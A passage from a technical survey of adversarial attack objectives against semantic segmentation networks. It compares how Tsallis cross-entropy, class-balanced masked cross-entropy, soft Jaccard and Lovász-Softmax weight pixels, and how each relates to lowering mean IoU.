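Matyasko and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a family of losses that let the attacker move this peak. Tsallis cross-entropy has a parameter $q$:

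$$L_q = \frac{1-p^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

As $q$ approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At $q = 0$ it is $1-p$, and its sum over pixels is the expected number of errors if the model drew each label at random from its own probabilities. For every $q$ below 1, each pixel's loss lies between 0 and $1/(1-q)$.

The derivative of $L_q$ with respect to $p$ is $-p^{-q}$, which is the cross-entropy derivative $-1/p$ multiplied by $p^{1-q}$. The gradient on the true-class logit therefore has size $p^{1-q}(1-p)$. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

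$$\frac{1-q}{p} = \frac{1}{1-p} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^\star = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

The peak is at 0.75 for $q = -2$, at 0.5 for $q = 0$ and at 0.33 for $q = 0.5$, and it moves toward zero as $q$ approaches 1. Matyasko and colleagues derive the same formula from the lower bound on the gradient's squared length over all logits, so the peak is only approximate for the full gradient.

Their attack, TsallisPGD, raises $q$ linearly from $-2$ to 1, so like SegPGD it ends with plain cross-entropy. In a run of 300 steps, the peak starts at 0.75, reaches 0.6 after about 150 steps and 0.5 after about 200, then falls towards zero in the last third. The attack therefore first focuses on pixels that the model classifies correctly with fair confidence, and later gives more weight to pixels that have flipped. Matyasko and colleagues found that no fixed $q$ worked best across datasets, models and radii,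 so they ranked six candidate schedules on held-out validation images and chose this one.

### What the reweighting costs

The table compares the size of the gradient on the true-class logit for the same three pixels. It assumes that a single rival class holds the remaining probability and that the borderline pixel is still correct. The last column gives the confidently wrong pixel's weight divided by the confidently right pixel's weight.

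| Objective | $p = 0.999$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.001$ | Wrong ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.0010 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 999 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.0010 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.0010 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.00075 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 333 |
| SegPGD, last step | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.50 | about 990 |
| CosPGD (softmax) | 0.0010 | 0.35 | 0.0010 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.00035 | 0.14 | 0.0035 | 10 |
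| Tsallis, $q = -2$ | 0.0010 | 0.06 | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 |
| Tsallis, $q = 0$ | 0.0010 | 0.25 | 0.0010 | 1 |

Cross-entropy gives a confidently wrong pixel almost a thousand times the weight of a confidently right one. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) objective reduces the ratio to ten. The main effect of the JS objective is to concentrate the gradient on pixels near the decision boundary, where both right and wrong pixels matter.

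Every replacement keeps the factor $1-p$, so a confidently right pixel still gets little weight in absolute terms. Only its weight relative to other pixels changes. It has 0.2% of the borderline pixel's weight under cross-entropy and 1.6% under Tsallis cross-entropy with $q = -2$.

It is unclear whether an attack should concentrate on such pixels at all. EroSeg, the attack in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, starts with correct pixels whose confidence is below 0.8 and then raises this threshold, on the theory that errors at vulnerable pixels spread to stable ones nearby. In a preliminary test, attacking only correct pixels with a confidence of 1 had very little effect. This may simply be because the factor $1-p$ is close to zero at these pixels, so they supply almost no gradient.

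TsallisPGD and EroSeg overlap more than their descriptions suggest, although TsallisPGD appears to work in the opposite order, from high confidence to low. The Tsallis weight at $q = -2$ peaks at a confidence of 0.75, within EroSeg's initial range. EroSeg's threshold, $1 - 0.2\,e^{-0.8t}$, passes 0.99 by the fourth step. After that, EroSeg excludes few correct pixels and differs from masked cross-entropy mainly by giving foreground pixels extra weight.

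Bounded losses avoid the sudden jumps of a mask, but they give little weight to confident errors. Croce and colleagues note that this is undesirable in image classification, because it makes very confident wrong predictions hard to change. In attacks on segmentation, it is mostly useful, because a confidently misclassified pixel is unlikely to become correct again. However, the attack has almost no influence on which wrong label such a pixel keeps, and a different wrong label might lower mIoU further. The low weight on confident errors also makes these losses unsuitable for training, where such errors need the largest correction. Croce and colleagues tried them in adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy.

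The best compromise may depend on the radius. At a large radius, the attack can push many pixels far past the boundary, so they rarely revert, and masking them leaves the gradient to the pixels that are still correct. At a small radius, most flipped pixels stay close to the boundary and may revert if the objective ignores them. Croce and colleagues conjecture that this explains why masked cross-entropy tended to do better at larger radii and the JS divergence at smaller ones. They did not test this directly, for example by counting the pixels that reverted under each objective.

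The formulas also leave out one factor of the input gradient, $\nabla_x u_{ak}$. This factor differs between pixels, so two pixels with the same $p$ can respond very differently to a change in the image. A weighting that looks ideal according to the formulas may therefore work less well on a particular network, which could be one reason the best fixed $q$ varies between models.

### The same weight for every class

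Every objective in the table weights a pixel by its predicted probabilities, and some also consider whether the pixel is classified correctly or how far the attack has progressed. The true class only determines which probability is $p$. A rider pixel and a road pixel with the same probabilities therefore get the same weight, although the rider pixel usually affects mIoU far more.

These objectives do not steer pixels towards the most damaging wrong label either. For each of them, the gradient on a wrong-class logit is proportional to that class's current probability:

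$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k} = (\text{weight of the pixel}) \times \frac{p_k}{1-p} \qquad (k \neq y)$$

An attack that maximises cross-entropy pushes a pixel most strongly towards the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. If a road pixel has a probability of 0.3 for car and 0.03 for rider, the push towards car is ten times as strong, although labelling the pixel as rider would lower mIoU more.

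The attacks described here therefore target pixel accuracy. They lower mIoU as a by-product, because each newly misclassified pixel removes a true positive from its class. When the radius is large enough to flip every pixel, accuracy and mIoU both fall to zero regardless of class. At smaller radii, the attack can flip only some pixels, and the remaining mIoU depends on which ones. Weighting each pixel by the inverse of its class's size directly accounts for this dependence.

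EroSeg partly corrects for class imbalance by giving foreground pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3, which shifts the attack away from the background, which covers most of PASCAL VOC. But it gives all 20 object classes the same weight, regardless of how common they are.

Evaluators still rely heavily on objectives without class weights. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark that covers 76 segmentation models, measures reliability as the lowest mIoU under 20-step PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD attacks. It justifies the small number of steps by its aim of comparing models. Yet a model that protects rare classes poorly could rank too high, since none of the three attacks gives those classes extra weight.

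## Weighting pixels by class to lower an upper bound on mean IoU

In *Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023), the first version of their paper, Croce, Singh and Hein designed their attacks to lower pixel accuracy. In the later version, Croce and colleagues added class-balanced masked cross-entropy (MCE-Bal), the main published attack objective aimed at mIoU. It weights each pixel by one over the number of pixels in its true class, a weighting derived from an upper bound on dataset mIoU.

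### From IoU to class-balanced accuracy

Let $N_s$ be the number of pixels in the test set whose true class is $s$. Each of these pixels is either a true positive or a false negative, so $TP_s + FN_s = N_s$ and

$$\text{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{N_s + FP_s} \;\le\; \frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

Dropping the false positives from the denominator either increases the fraction or leaves it the same. The right-hand side is the accuracy on the class's own pixels. If a model finds 80 of 100 pedestrian pixels and labels 60 other pixels as pedestrian, the pedestrian accuracy is 80% and the IoU is 80/160, or 50%.

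Averaging both sides over the $K$ classes gives

$$\text{mIoU} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

The right-hand side is class-balanced accuracy. It ignores false positives, which is what makes it useful to an attacker. The number of true positives is a sum over pixels, so the whole bound is a sum over images and pixels:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{TP_s}{N_s} = \sum_{n}\;\sum_{a \,\in\, \text{image } n} \frac{\mathbb{1}[\arg\max_j u_{aj} = y_a]}{K\,N_{y_a}}$$

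A correctly classified pixel of class $s$ adds $1/(K N_s)$ to the bound, and a misclassified pixel adds nothing. The counts $N_s$ come from the annotations, so no perturbation can change them. An attacker can therefore minimise the bound by minimising each image's contribution separately, which is impossible for dataset mIoU itself.

In the earlier example with 1,200 car pixels, the perturbation that made the model label 150 non-car pixels as car lowered car IoU by 11.1 or 2.8 points, depending on the other images, but left car accuracy unchanged. The perturbation that made the model miss 100 car pixels lowered car accuracy by 8.3 points, regardless of the other images.

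The gap between the two scores follows from writing $A_s$ for the accuracy on class $s$:

$$\text{IoU}_s = \frac{A_s}{1 + FP_s/N_s}$$

The two sides of the bound are equal for a class with no false positives, and also for one with no true positives, since both are then zero. Otherwise the gap depends on the number of false positives relative to the size of the class, so it can be very wide for rare classes. Suppose a test set contains 1,000,000 road pixels and 100 rider pixels, and a model labels 1% of the road as rider but makes no other mistakes. The rider accuracy is 100%, but the rider IoU is 100/10,100, or about 1%. Averaged over the two classes, the bound is 99.5% and mIoU is 50.0%.

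Under a strong attack, class-averaged accuracy and mIoU are both close to zero, so the gap between them is small in percentage points. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports both scores for two ADE20K models after 40 steps of PGD at a radius of 2/255. SegFormer had a class-averaged accuracy of 6.73% and an mIoU of 3.8%, and Mask2Former had 0.97% and 0.35%. Class-averaged accuracy, the upper bound, was about 1.8 times the mIoU for SegFormer and 2.8 times for Mask2Former.

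### Why the bound must lie above the score

Class-balanced accuracy is an upper bound on mIoU, so an attack that lowers it to 5% guarantees that mIoU is at most 5%. Reducing a lower bound, such as the IoU of the worst class, gives no such guarantee. On a benchmark with 19 classes, an attacker can bring the worst-class IoU to zero by erasing one small class, but if the other 18 remain almost intact, mIoU is still close to 95%.

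*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for image classifiers. It uses classification error, which the attacker wants to raise, whereas the attacker wants to lower mean IoU. The attacker should therefore maximise a lower bound on the error, while the defender should minimise an upper bound on it. Cross-entropy suits the defender because a misclassified image has a true-class probability of at most one half, and so a cross-entropy of at least 0.69. If the loss on an image is below that value, the prediction must be correct.

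Raising cross-entropy guarantees nothing, however. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument and notes that the surrogate can become arbitrarily large while the error stays at zero. Robey and colleagues give an example with two possible outputs. In output A, the probabilities are almost equal across all classes, with the true class slightly ahead. In output B, two classes share almost all the probability, and the wrong one is slightly ahead. With 19 classes and a lead of 0.01 over an equal share, the numbers are as follows:

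| Output | True-class probability | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.063 | 2.77 | Correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A and fails, although B was available. The same can happen at any pixel of a segmentation model.

For a classifier, Robey and colleagues avoid the problem by running a separate attack for each wrong class. Each attack maximises that class's logit minus the true-class logit, and the evaluator keeps the result with the largest difference. Robey and colleagues prove this is equivalent to maximising the classification error if each attack finds its maximum. On robust classifiers of small photographs, the method matched AutoAttack, a widely used ensemble of attacks.

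The method does not carry over directly to segmentation, because each pixel can have a different best wrong class. With 18 wrong classes and 500,000 pixels, there are $18^{500{,}000}$ combinations to try. The attacker therefore still needs an approximation, even after choosing a bound in the right direction.

### The MCE-Bal objective

Each correct pixel of class $s$ contributes $1/(K N_s)$ to the bound, and the attacker wants to make it wrong. Croce and colleagues replace the indicator of correctness, which has no useful gradient, with masked cross-entropy, and keep the class weight:

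$$L_{\text{MCE-Bal}} = \frac{1}{N_y}\cdot\mathbb{1}[\arg\max_j u_j = y]\cdot(-\log p)$$

Here $y$ is the pixel's true class and $p$ is the probability the model gives it. The factor $1/K$ is the same for every pixel, so they can leave it out. They take $N_y$ from the training images, not from the test set. The procedure is:

1. Count the pixels of each class in the training labels. This happens once and does not involve the model.
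2. At each step, run the model on the current image and find the pixels that are still correct.
3. Multiply the cross-entropy of each correct pixel by $1/N_y$ and give the other pixels a weight of zero.
4. Sum over pixels, compute the gradient with respect to the image and take a PGD or APGD step.

PGD uses the sign of the gradient, so multiplying all the weights by the same constant doesn't change the attack. This scaling may be necessary in 16-bit arithmetic, where the weight of a class with a billion training pixels, $10^{-9}$, rounds to zero.

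On PASCAL VOC, the weights change the objective greatly. Background pixels make up 74% of the validation set, so they account for 74% of pixel accuracy, but they account for only 4.8% of the bound, where the background is one of 21 equally weighted classes. The 20 object classes make up the other 26% of the pixels, an average of 1.3% each. If the training images have similar proportions, a pixel from an object class of average size gets about 57 times the weight of a background pixel. With EroSeg's fixed weights, the ratio is only 2.3.

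The inequality between mIoU and class-balanced accuracy is exact, but MCE-Bal is not a bound on either. A correct pixel has a true-class probability of at least $1/K$, so its cross-entropy lies between 0 and $\log K$. A misclassified pixel contributes zero, the same as a pixel that is correct with complete confidence. MCE-Bal can therefore be near zero both for a perfect segmentation and for one in which every pixel is wrong. At its maximum, every pixel is on the verge of being misclassified, but class-balanced accuracy is still 100%.

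An evaluator therefore cannot judge the attack by the value of its objective. The guarantee applies only to class-balanced accuracy measured on the attacked output, and anyone who can measure that can also measure mIoU. In practice, the bound is useful for the weights it provides. Only experiments can show whether masked cross-entropy with these weights lowers mIoU. In tests by Croce and colleagues, it gave the lowest mIoU of five single attacks in 15 of 18 cases.

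An attacker could construct a differentiable objective that is a true upper bound on mIoU. Let $m$ be a pixel's true-class logit minus its largest other logit. The function $\log_2(1+e^m)$ is always positive, and it is at least 1 when the pixel is correct, because then $m \ge 0$. Multiplying it by $1/(K N_y)$ and summing over all pixels gives an upper bound on class-balanced accuracy, and therefore on mIoU.

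Croce and colleagues do not use this construction, and its bound can be too loose to be useful. A correct pixel with a margin of 10 contributes as much as 14 barely correct ones, so the bound can be far above 100%. Its slope is also steepest for the pixels with the largest margins, which are usually the hardest to flip. Masked cross-entropy does not guarantee an upper bound on mean IoU, but it directs more of the gradient to pixels near the decision boundary.

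### What the bound leaves out

Class-balanced accuracy depends on which pixels are wrong, but not on the wrong labels they receive. Take an image with 60 road, 30 building and 10 pedestrian pixels, all labelled correctly, and treat it as the whole test set. An attack can flip ten pixels of one class to another class:

| Flip | Class-balanced accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Road to building | 94.4% | 86.1% |
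| Road to pedestrian | 94.4% | 77.8% |
| Building to road | 88.9% | 84.1% |
| Building to pedestrian | 88.9% | 72.2% |
| Pedestrian to road | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| Pedestrian to building | 66.7% | 58.3% |

If an attack relabels ten road pixels as building, the road IoU is 50/60 and the building IoU is 30/40, while the pedestrian IoU stays at 100%. Relabelling the same pixels as pedestrian instead doesn't change the building IoU but halves the pedestrian IoU to 10/20. The mIoU differs by more than eight points between the two cases, but class-balanced accuracy is the same because the model misses the same ten road pixels in both.

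Pedestrian pixels are the best targets by both the bound and mIoU, whichever wrong label they receive. The bound is less reliable for the two larger classes. Flipping building pixels to road lowers class-balanced accuracy more than flipping road pixels to pedestrian does (to 88.9% against 94.4%), but it lowers mIoU less (to 84.1% against 77.8%).

The choice of wrong label matters even more when the attack changes the predicted labels of most pixels. If the model labels all 100 pixels as road, class-balanced accuracy is 33.3%, since one class of three is entirely right, and mIoU is 60%/3, or 20%. If it labels all 100 pixels as pedestrian, class-balanced accuracy is still 33.3%, but mIoU is 10%/3, or 3.3%. An attacker guided only by the bound has no reason to prefer the second output.

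MCE-Bal also misses chances to lower mIoU further by changing pixels that are already misclassified. Once the model has labelled ten road pixels as building, switching their label to pedestrian would lower mIoU from 86.1% to 77.8%. The mask gives these pixels zero weight, so they don't affect the gradient and can change class again only as a side effect of attacking other pixels. Removing the mask would not solve the problem, because cross-entropy favours the most probable wrong class, which may not be rare.

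Apart from the factor $1/K$, a single flip from class $s$ to class $t$ lowers mIoU by about $1/U_s + \text{IoU}_t/U_t$, according to the earlier formula, whereas it lowers the bound by $1/N_s$. The bound omits the effect of the wrong label, $\text{IoU}_t/U_t$, and replaces the union $U_s$ with the smaller count $N_s$.

The replacement hardly matters while the class has few false positives. But suppose a class has 1,000 pixels and the attack has already made the model label 9,000 other pixels as this class, so its union is 10,000. Flipping one of its remaining correct pixels lowers its IoU by 0.01 points but lowers its accuracy, which the bound uses, by 0.1 points. The weights in MCE-Bal stay fixed throughout the attack, so they overstate the value of these pixels tenfold. Objectives that count false positives, such as soft Jaccard, address both omissions.

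### Rare classes and the source of the counts

Weighting classes by their inverse pixel counts can produce extreme weights. Suppose the training set has 100,000 road pixels for every rider pixel, and one image contains 100,000 road pixels and 100 rider pixels. Each rider pixel has 100,000 times the weight of a road pixel, so the rider pixels have 99% of the total weight in the image. The direction of the attack depends almost entirely on them until their predictions flip, unless the model is so confident about them that their gradients are tiny.

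This may be reasonable for dataset mIoU. If the class has only 1,000 pixels in the whole test set, those 100 pixels make up a tenth of its accuracy. The mask also limits the effect, because the rider pixels drop out of the gradient once they are misclassified, and the attack can then focus on the road. But if the attack cannot flip the rider pixels within the radius, they keep their weight and may hinder progress on thousands of road pixels that would flip easily.

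Class weights can also amplify the oscillation that masking causes. When a rider pixel becomes misclassified, masking removes a term with 100,000 times the usual weight from the gradient. If the next step restores the correct label, the term returns at full size and can reverse the direction of the attack. Capping the largest weights could reduce this effect, but the objective would then no longer match the bound.

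The black-box attack *SegPAR* deals with neglected classes without weights. It divides the image into regions by the class the model predicts for each pixel of the clean image. In each class's region, a reinforcement-learning agent chooses a fixed number of pixels to change and receives a separate reward for the labels that flip there. This prevents the attack from using all its queries on one large or easily attacked region.

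On Cityscapes, *SegPAR* reduced the mIoU of a PSPNet from 79.3% to 5.7%, while RFPAR, a predecessor that searches the whole image at once, lowered it to 15.3%. The two attacks also use different reward formulas, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of searching class by class. *SegPAR*'s reward counts flipped pixels without dividing by class size, so the attack does not minimise class-balanced accuracy, even though it searches each class separately.

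Taking the counts from the training set adds another approximation. The bound requires the number of pixels of each class in the images that the evaluator actually scores. Let $M_s$ be the training count. With weights of $1/M_s$, the total weight of the correct pixels in the test set is

$$\sum_s \frac{TP_s}{M_s} = \sum_s \frac{N_s}{M_s}\,A_s$$

If the test set is a tenth of the size of the training set and has the same class proportions, every ratio $N_s/M_s$ is 0.1 and the objective still weights all classes equally. If the ratio is 0.3 for trains and 0.05 for riders, the objective weights accuracy on trains six times as heavily as accuracy on riders, although mIoU weights the two classes equally.

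Such differences are most likely for rare classes, whose pixels may come from only a few images, but they are also likely when an evaluator attacks a small subset to save time. Counting the pixels of each class in the test labels corrects for them. The evaluator already needs these labels to compute cross-entropy, so the count takes only one pass over the annotations. It should come after any resizing and cropping, and should include the background if the score does. Using test counts also avoids a division by zero when a class occurs in the test images but not in the training images.

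The advantage of training counts is that the attack on an image does not depend on which other images the evaluator includes, so results from a subset can be reused in a full evaluation. With test counts, adding images changes the weights, so matching the bound exactly requires rerunning every attack.

### Weights for image-wise mIoU

The same inequality holds within a single image. Let $N_{sn}$ be the number of pixels of class $s$ in image $n$, and let $K_n$ be the number of classes in that image's ground truth. If the evaluator leaves classes outside the ground truth out of the average, then

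$$\text{mIoU}_{\text{image}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K_n}\sum_{s}\frac{TP_{sn}}{N_{sn}}$$

where $N$ is the number of images. A correct pixel of class $s$ now has a weight proportional to $1/(K_n N_{sn})$. The factor $1/K_n$ is the same for all pixels of an image, so an attacker who perturbs one image at a time can drop it. This gives a variant of MCE-Bal in which $N_y$ is the number of pixels of the true class in the image under attack. It needs no dataset statistics, and every class in the image starts with the same total weight.

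The two sets of weights can rank the pixels of an image in opposite orders. Suppose a dataset has 2 million bus pixels and 60 million car pixels, and one image in it has 200,000 bus pixels and 2,000 car pixels. A bus pixel in that image has 30 times the weight of a car pixel with dataset counts, but a car pixel has 100 times the weight of a bus pixel with image counts. An attacker should use dataset counts to lower dataset mIoU and image counts to lower image-wise mIoU.

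Weights based on pixel counts within each image can also be large for small fragments. If an image with ten classes has three fence pixels at its edge, each gets a weight of one third, and together they count as much as all the road pixels. This matches the metric, since misclassifying those three pixels lowers the image's mIoU by up to ten points.

How mIoU treats absent classes determines whether the bound is useful. Under the 2013 convention of Csurka, Larlus and Perronnin, a class that the model predicts but that is absent from the ground truth enters the average with an IoU of zero. This can only lower mIoU, so the bound still holds, but the attack does not exploit how easily a few pixels misclassified as an absent class can lower the score.

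If the evaluator sets 0/0 to 1, an absent class that the model doesn't predict gets a perfect IoU, and the bound must include these classes. For an ADE20K image that contains eight of the 150 classes, the bound is then at least 142/150, or 94.7%, even though wrongly assigning one pixel to each absent class would bring the actual mIoU close to zero. Lowering this bound is therefore pointless, and the attacker needs an objective that rewards false positives in absent classes.

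Weights based on image counts still favour large objects over small ones of the same class in the same image. Wang and colleagues compared the largest and smallest objects of each class and found that their sizes differ much less within an image than across a dataset, especially for "stuff" classes (regions such as road and sky). *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) proposes a score that evaluates each object separately. An attack based on this score would weight each pixel by the inverse of its object's size, which requires annotations that separate one car from the next.

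The image-wise variant is a derivation, not an established attack. Croce and colleagues tested MCE-Bal with training-set counts and scored it by dataset mIoU. Halmosi and colleagues reported image-wise mIoU, but none of their ten attacks uses class weights. Four of these attacks come from the first version of the work by Croce and colleagues, including one that Halmosi and colleagues call SEA-BCE, for balanced cross-entropy. Despite its name, SEA-BCE uses the SegPGD loss, which does not weight pixels by class.

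Even without class weights, these attacks often erased small objects while large ones remained, so it is unclear how much further image-based weights would lower the score. An evaluator could test this by running the masked cross-entropy attack on the same model with no class weights, with weights from dataset counts, and with weights from image counts, then comparing the image-wise mIoU.

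## Smooth approximations of the IoU: soft Jaccard, Lovász-Softmax and Houdini

MCE-Bal leaves false positives out of the IoU formula, so it does not favor one wrong label over another. An attacker can instead keep the whole formula and make it differentiable. Soft Jaccard and Lovász-Softmax do this by using predicted probabilities in place of hard labels. Houdini keeps the measured score and multiplies it by a smooth function of the network's outputs. Of the three, soft Jaccard's gradient best matches how flipping a pixel changes mIoU. However, researchers developed soft Jaccard and Lovász-Softmax for training, and few have tested them as attacks.

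### Soft Jaccard

The Jaccard index is another name for the IoU. Let $p_{ac}$ be the probability of class $c$ at pixel $a$ of an image, and $N_c$ the number of pixels whose true class is $c$. The soft intersection, soft union and soft Jaccard index are

$$I_c = \sum_{a:\,y_a = c} p_{ac}, \qquad U_c = N_c + \sum_{a:\,y_a \neq c} p_{ac}, \qquad J_c = \frac{I_c}{U_c}$$

If every probability is 0 or 1, $I_c$ is the number of true positives and $U_c$ is the usual union, so $J_c$ equals the IoU. The attacker minimises the average of $J_c$ over the classes.

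On a pixel of class $c$, the probability of $c$ appears only in the intersection. On any other pixel, it appears only in the union. The derivatives are therefore

$$\frac{\partial J_c}{\partial p_{ac}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{U_c} & \text{if } y_a = c \\[2ex] -\dfrac{I_c}{U_c^2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an attack moves a small amount of probability $h$ at one pixel from the true class $s$ to a wrong class $t$. $J_s$ falls by $h/U_s$, and $J_t$ falls by $h\,I_t/U_t^2$, which equals $h\,J_t/U_t$. The sum of the soft IoUs changes by

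$$-h\left(\frac{1}{U_s} + \frac{J_t}{U_t}\right)$$

These two terms match those in the formula for one flipped pixel, but with soft counts instead of hard ones. The second term, which MCE-Bal omits, favours the more damaging wrong labels. The first term uses the current union, so, unlike MCE-Bal, it does not overstate the value of pixels in a class that has already gained many false positives.

Unlike masked cross-entropy, soft Jaccard also lets the attack exploit pixels that are already misclassified. Moving probability $h$ from one wrong class $t$ to another wrong class $r$ changes the sum by $h(J_t/U_t - J_r/U_r)$, which lowers it whenever $J_r/U_r > J_t/U_t$.

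An attack changes the logits, not the probabilities directly, so the gradient also passes through the softmax. Write $p$ for the probability of the true class $y$ and $p_k$ for that of a wrong class $k$. The gradient of the summed soft IoUs on the true-class logit is

$$p\,(1-p)\left[\frac{1}{U_y} + \sum_{k \neq y} \frac{p_k}{1-p}\,\frac{J_k}{U_k}\right]$$

The bracket contains the flip formula averaged over the wrong classes, weighted by their share of the remaining probability. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the confidence profile of Tsallis cross-entropy with $q = 0$, so soft Jaccard avoids cross-entropy's main fault without requiring a mask.

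The softmax also weakens the preference for damaging labels, because the push towards a wrong class is proportional to that class's current probability:

$$p_k\left[\frac{J_k}{U_k} + \frac{p}{U_y} - \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,\frac{J_j}{U_j}\right]$$

Cross-entropy pushes the earlier road pixel, with probabilities of 0.67 for road, 0.3 for car and 0.03 for rider, mostly towards car. With the unions and IoUs from the earlier 19-class example, soft Jaccard pushes it about 9% more strongly towards rider than towards car. But if the probabilities are 0.697 for road and 0.003 for rider, with car still at 0.3, the push towards car is about 12 times as strong as the push towards rider. So soft Jaccard can affect which of several plausible wrong labels a pixel gets, but it rarely produces an implausible one.

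### Lower soft Jaccard without lower mIoU

Soft Jaccard is not a bound on mIoU in either direction. Consider an image with two classes of 50 pixels each, in which every pixel has the same true-class probability:

| True-class probability | Soft Jaccard | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90.5% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 37.9% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 29.0% | 0% |

Most of the fall in soft Jaccard happens before any predicted label flips, so an attack can lower it substantially by making the model less confident, without changing mIoU.

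Computed on one image, soft Jaccard approximates image-wise mIoU. For dataset mIoU, an attacker could calculate the pooled unions and IoUs of the clean predictions and hold them fixed. For each image, the attacker would then minimise

$$\sum_a \left(\frac{p_{a y_a}}{U_{y_a}} - \sum_{k \neq y_a} p_{ak}\,\frac{J_k}{U_k}\right)$$

The first pass over the images would change the totals greatly, so the attacker would recompute them and run the attack again. If the pooled rider IoU falls from 60% to 3%, the gain from each further false rider pixel falls at least twentyfold unless the rider union has shrunk. An attack that kept using the clean totals would go on producing false rider pixels long after they had stopped being useful. This scheme follows from the derivatives above, but it appears to be untested.

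If a class is absent from an image, its soft intersection $I_c$ is zero, so the derivative $-I_c/U_c^2$ is also zero and the attack gains nothing by predicting the class. This suits a version of image-wise mIoU that leaves absent classes out. If the evaluator counts them, the easiest way to lower the score is to assign one pixel to each absent class, but soft Jaccard provides no gradient toward doing so.

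Many implementations add a small constant $\gamma$ to the numerator and denominator to avoid division by zero, which can change the attack. An absent class whose probabilities add up to $P$ over the image has a score of $\gamma/(P+\gamma)$, and its derivative with respect to each of these probabilities has size $\gamma/(P+\gamma)^2$. For $P = 0.5$, this is 0.000004 if $\gamma$ is one millionth but 0.44 if $\gamma$ is 1. For comparison, the derivative for a pixel of a class with a union of 1,000 is 0.001. On a dataset such as ADE20K, where most classes are absent from any given image, a large constant could direct much of the attack towards classes that the evaluator doesn't count.

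### Dice

Medical researchers more often report the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the sizes of the predicted and true regions. In soft form this is

$$D_c = \frac{2I_c}{I_c + U_c} = \frac{2J_c}{1+J_c}$$

The Dice coefficient always rises with the IoU, or Jaccard index. For example, an IoU of 50% corresponds to a Dice coefficient of 66.7%. For a single class, the gradients of the two therefore differ only by a positive factor. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it takes the same steps with either objective.

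Soft Dice and soft Jaccard differ as objectives once the attacker averages over several classes. The slope of Dice with respect to Jaccard is $2/(1+J)^2$, which is 2 at an IoU of 0% and 0.5 at an IoU of 100%. Compared with soft Jaccard, Dice gives a class with an IoU of 10% about three times as much weight relative to a class with an IoU of 90%. An attack on average Dice therefore concentrates more on classes it has already damaged, which is a disadvantage if the attack is scored by mIoU.

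### Lovász-Softmax

Berman and colleagues start from the set $M$ of pixels that are wrong for a class $c$, either because they belong to $c$ and the model misses them or because it labels them $c$ by mistake. The Jaccard loss, one minus the IoU, depends only on this set:

$$\Delta(M) = \frac{|M|}{|\{y = c\} \cup M|}$$

This function is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns. Adding a pixel to a set of errors raises the loss by at most as much as adding it to a subset of that set. For instance, the first road pixel misclassified as pedestrian lowers the pedestrian IoU more than the hundredth does.

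$\Delta$ is defined only for whole errors, where each pixel is either right or wrong. The Lovász extension gives it a value for partial errors too. For each class, the computation has five steps:

1. Give every pixel an error, which is $1 - p_c$ if it belongs to class $c$ and $p_c$ if it does not.
2. Sort the pixels from the largest error to the smallest.
3. Add the pixels to $M$ one at a time in this order and compute the Jaccard loss after each addition.
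4. Take the increments, meaning the amount by which each pixel raised the loss.
5. Multiply each pixel's error by its increment and add up the products.

Lovász-Softmax is the average of these sums over the classes. The sorting takes the most time, but it remains fast even for large images.

Take four pixels and two classes, road and pedestrian. The table computes the sum for pedestrian, with the pixels already sorted by error:

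| Pixel | True class | Pedestrian probability | Error | Jaccard loss so far | Increment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Road | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.233 |
| B | Pedestrian | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.200 |
| C | Road | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 0.017 |
| D | Pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.025 |

The sum is 0.475. The model mislabels pixels A and B, so the actual Jaccard loss is 2/3. If all the errors were 0 or 1, the two values would be equal.

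The sum is also the average Jaccard loss over all cut-offs between 0 and 1, where a pixel counts as wrong if its error exceeds the cut-off. All four pixels count as wrong at cut-offs below 0.1, three between 0.1 and 0.2, two between 0.2 and 0.6, one between 0.6 and 0.7, and none above that. Weighting each interval's loss by its length again gives 0.475. With two classes, the model's predicted labels correspond to a cut-off of 0.5.

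Lovász-Softmax works well as a training loss. When Berman and colleagues trained the segmentation network DeepLab-v2 on PASCAL VOC, they obtained a validation mIoU of 76.56% with Lovász-Softmax and 74.64% with cross-entropy. They also tried an earlier two-class form of soft Jaccard but saw no consistent improvement in IoU. The losses may rank differently when used for an attack, because an attacker changes the image to lower the score, whereas training changes the network's weights to raise it.

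### What convexity is worth to an attacker

Berman and colleagues chose the Lovász extension because it is convex in the errors, so gradient descent on those errors leads to the global minimum from any starting point. Convexity doesn't guarantee that an attacker, who maximizes the loss, will find the global maximum, because gradient ascent may stop at a nearby local maximum even when another is much higher.

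Convexity does help in one way, because a convex function never lies below its tangent. If a step changes the errors in an uphill direction, the loss rises by at least as much as the gradient predicts. But this holds only for steps in the errors themselves. An attacker changes colour values, and the network and softmax between the image and the errors are not convex, so a step in the image can still overshoot.

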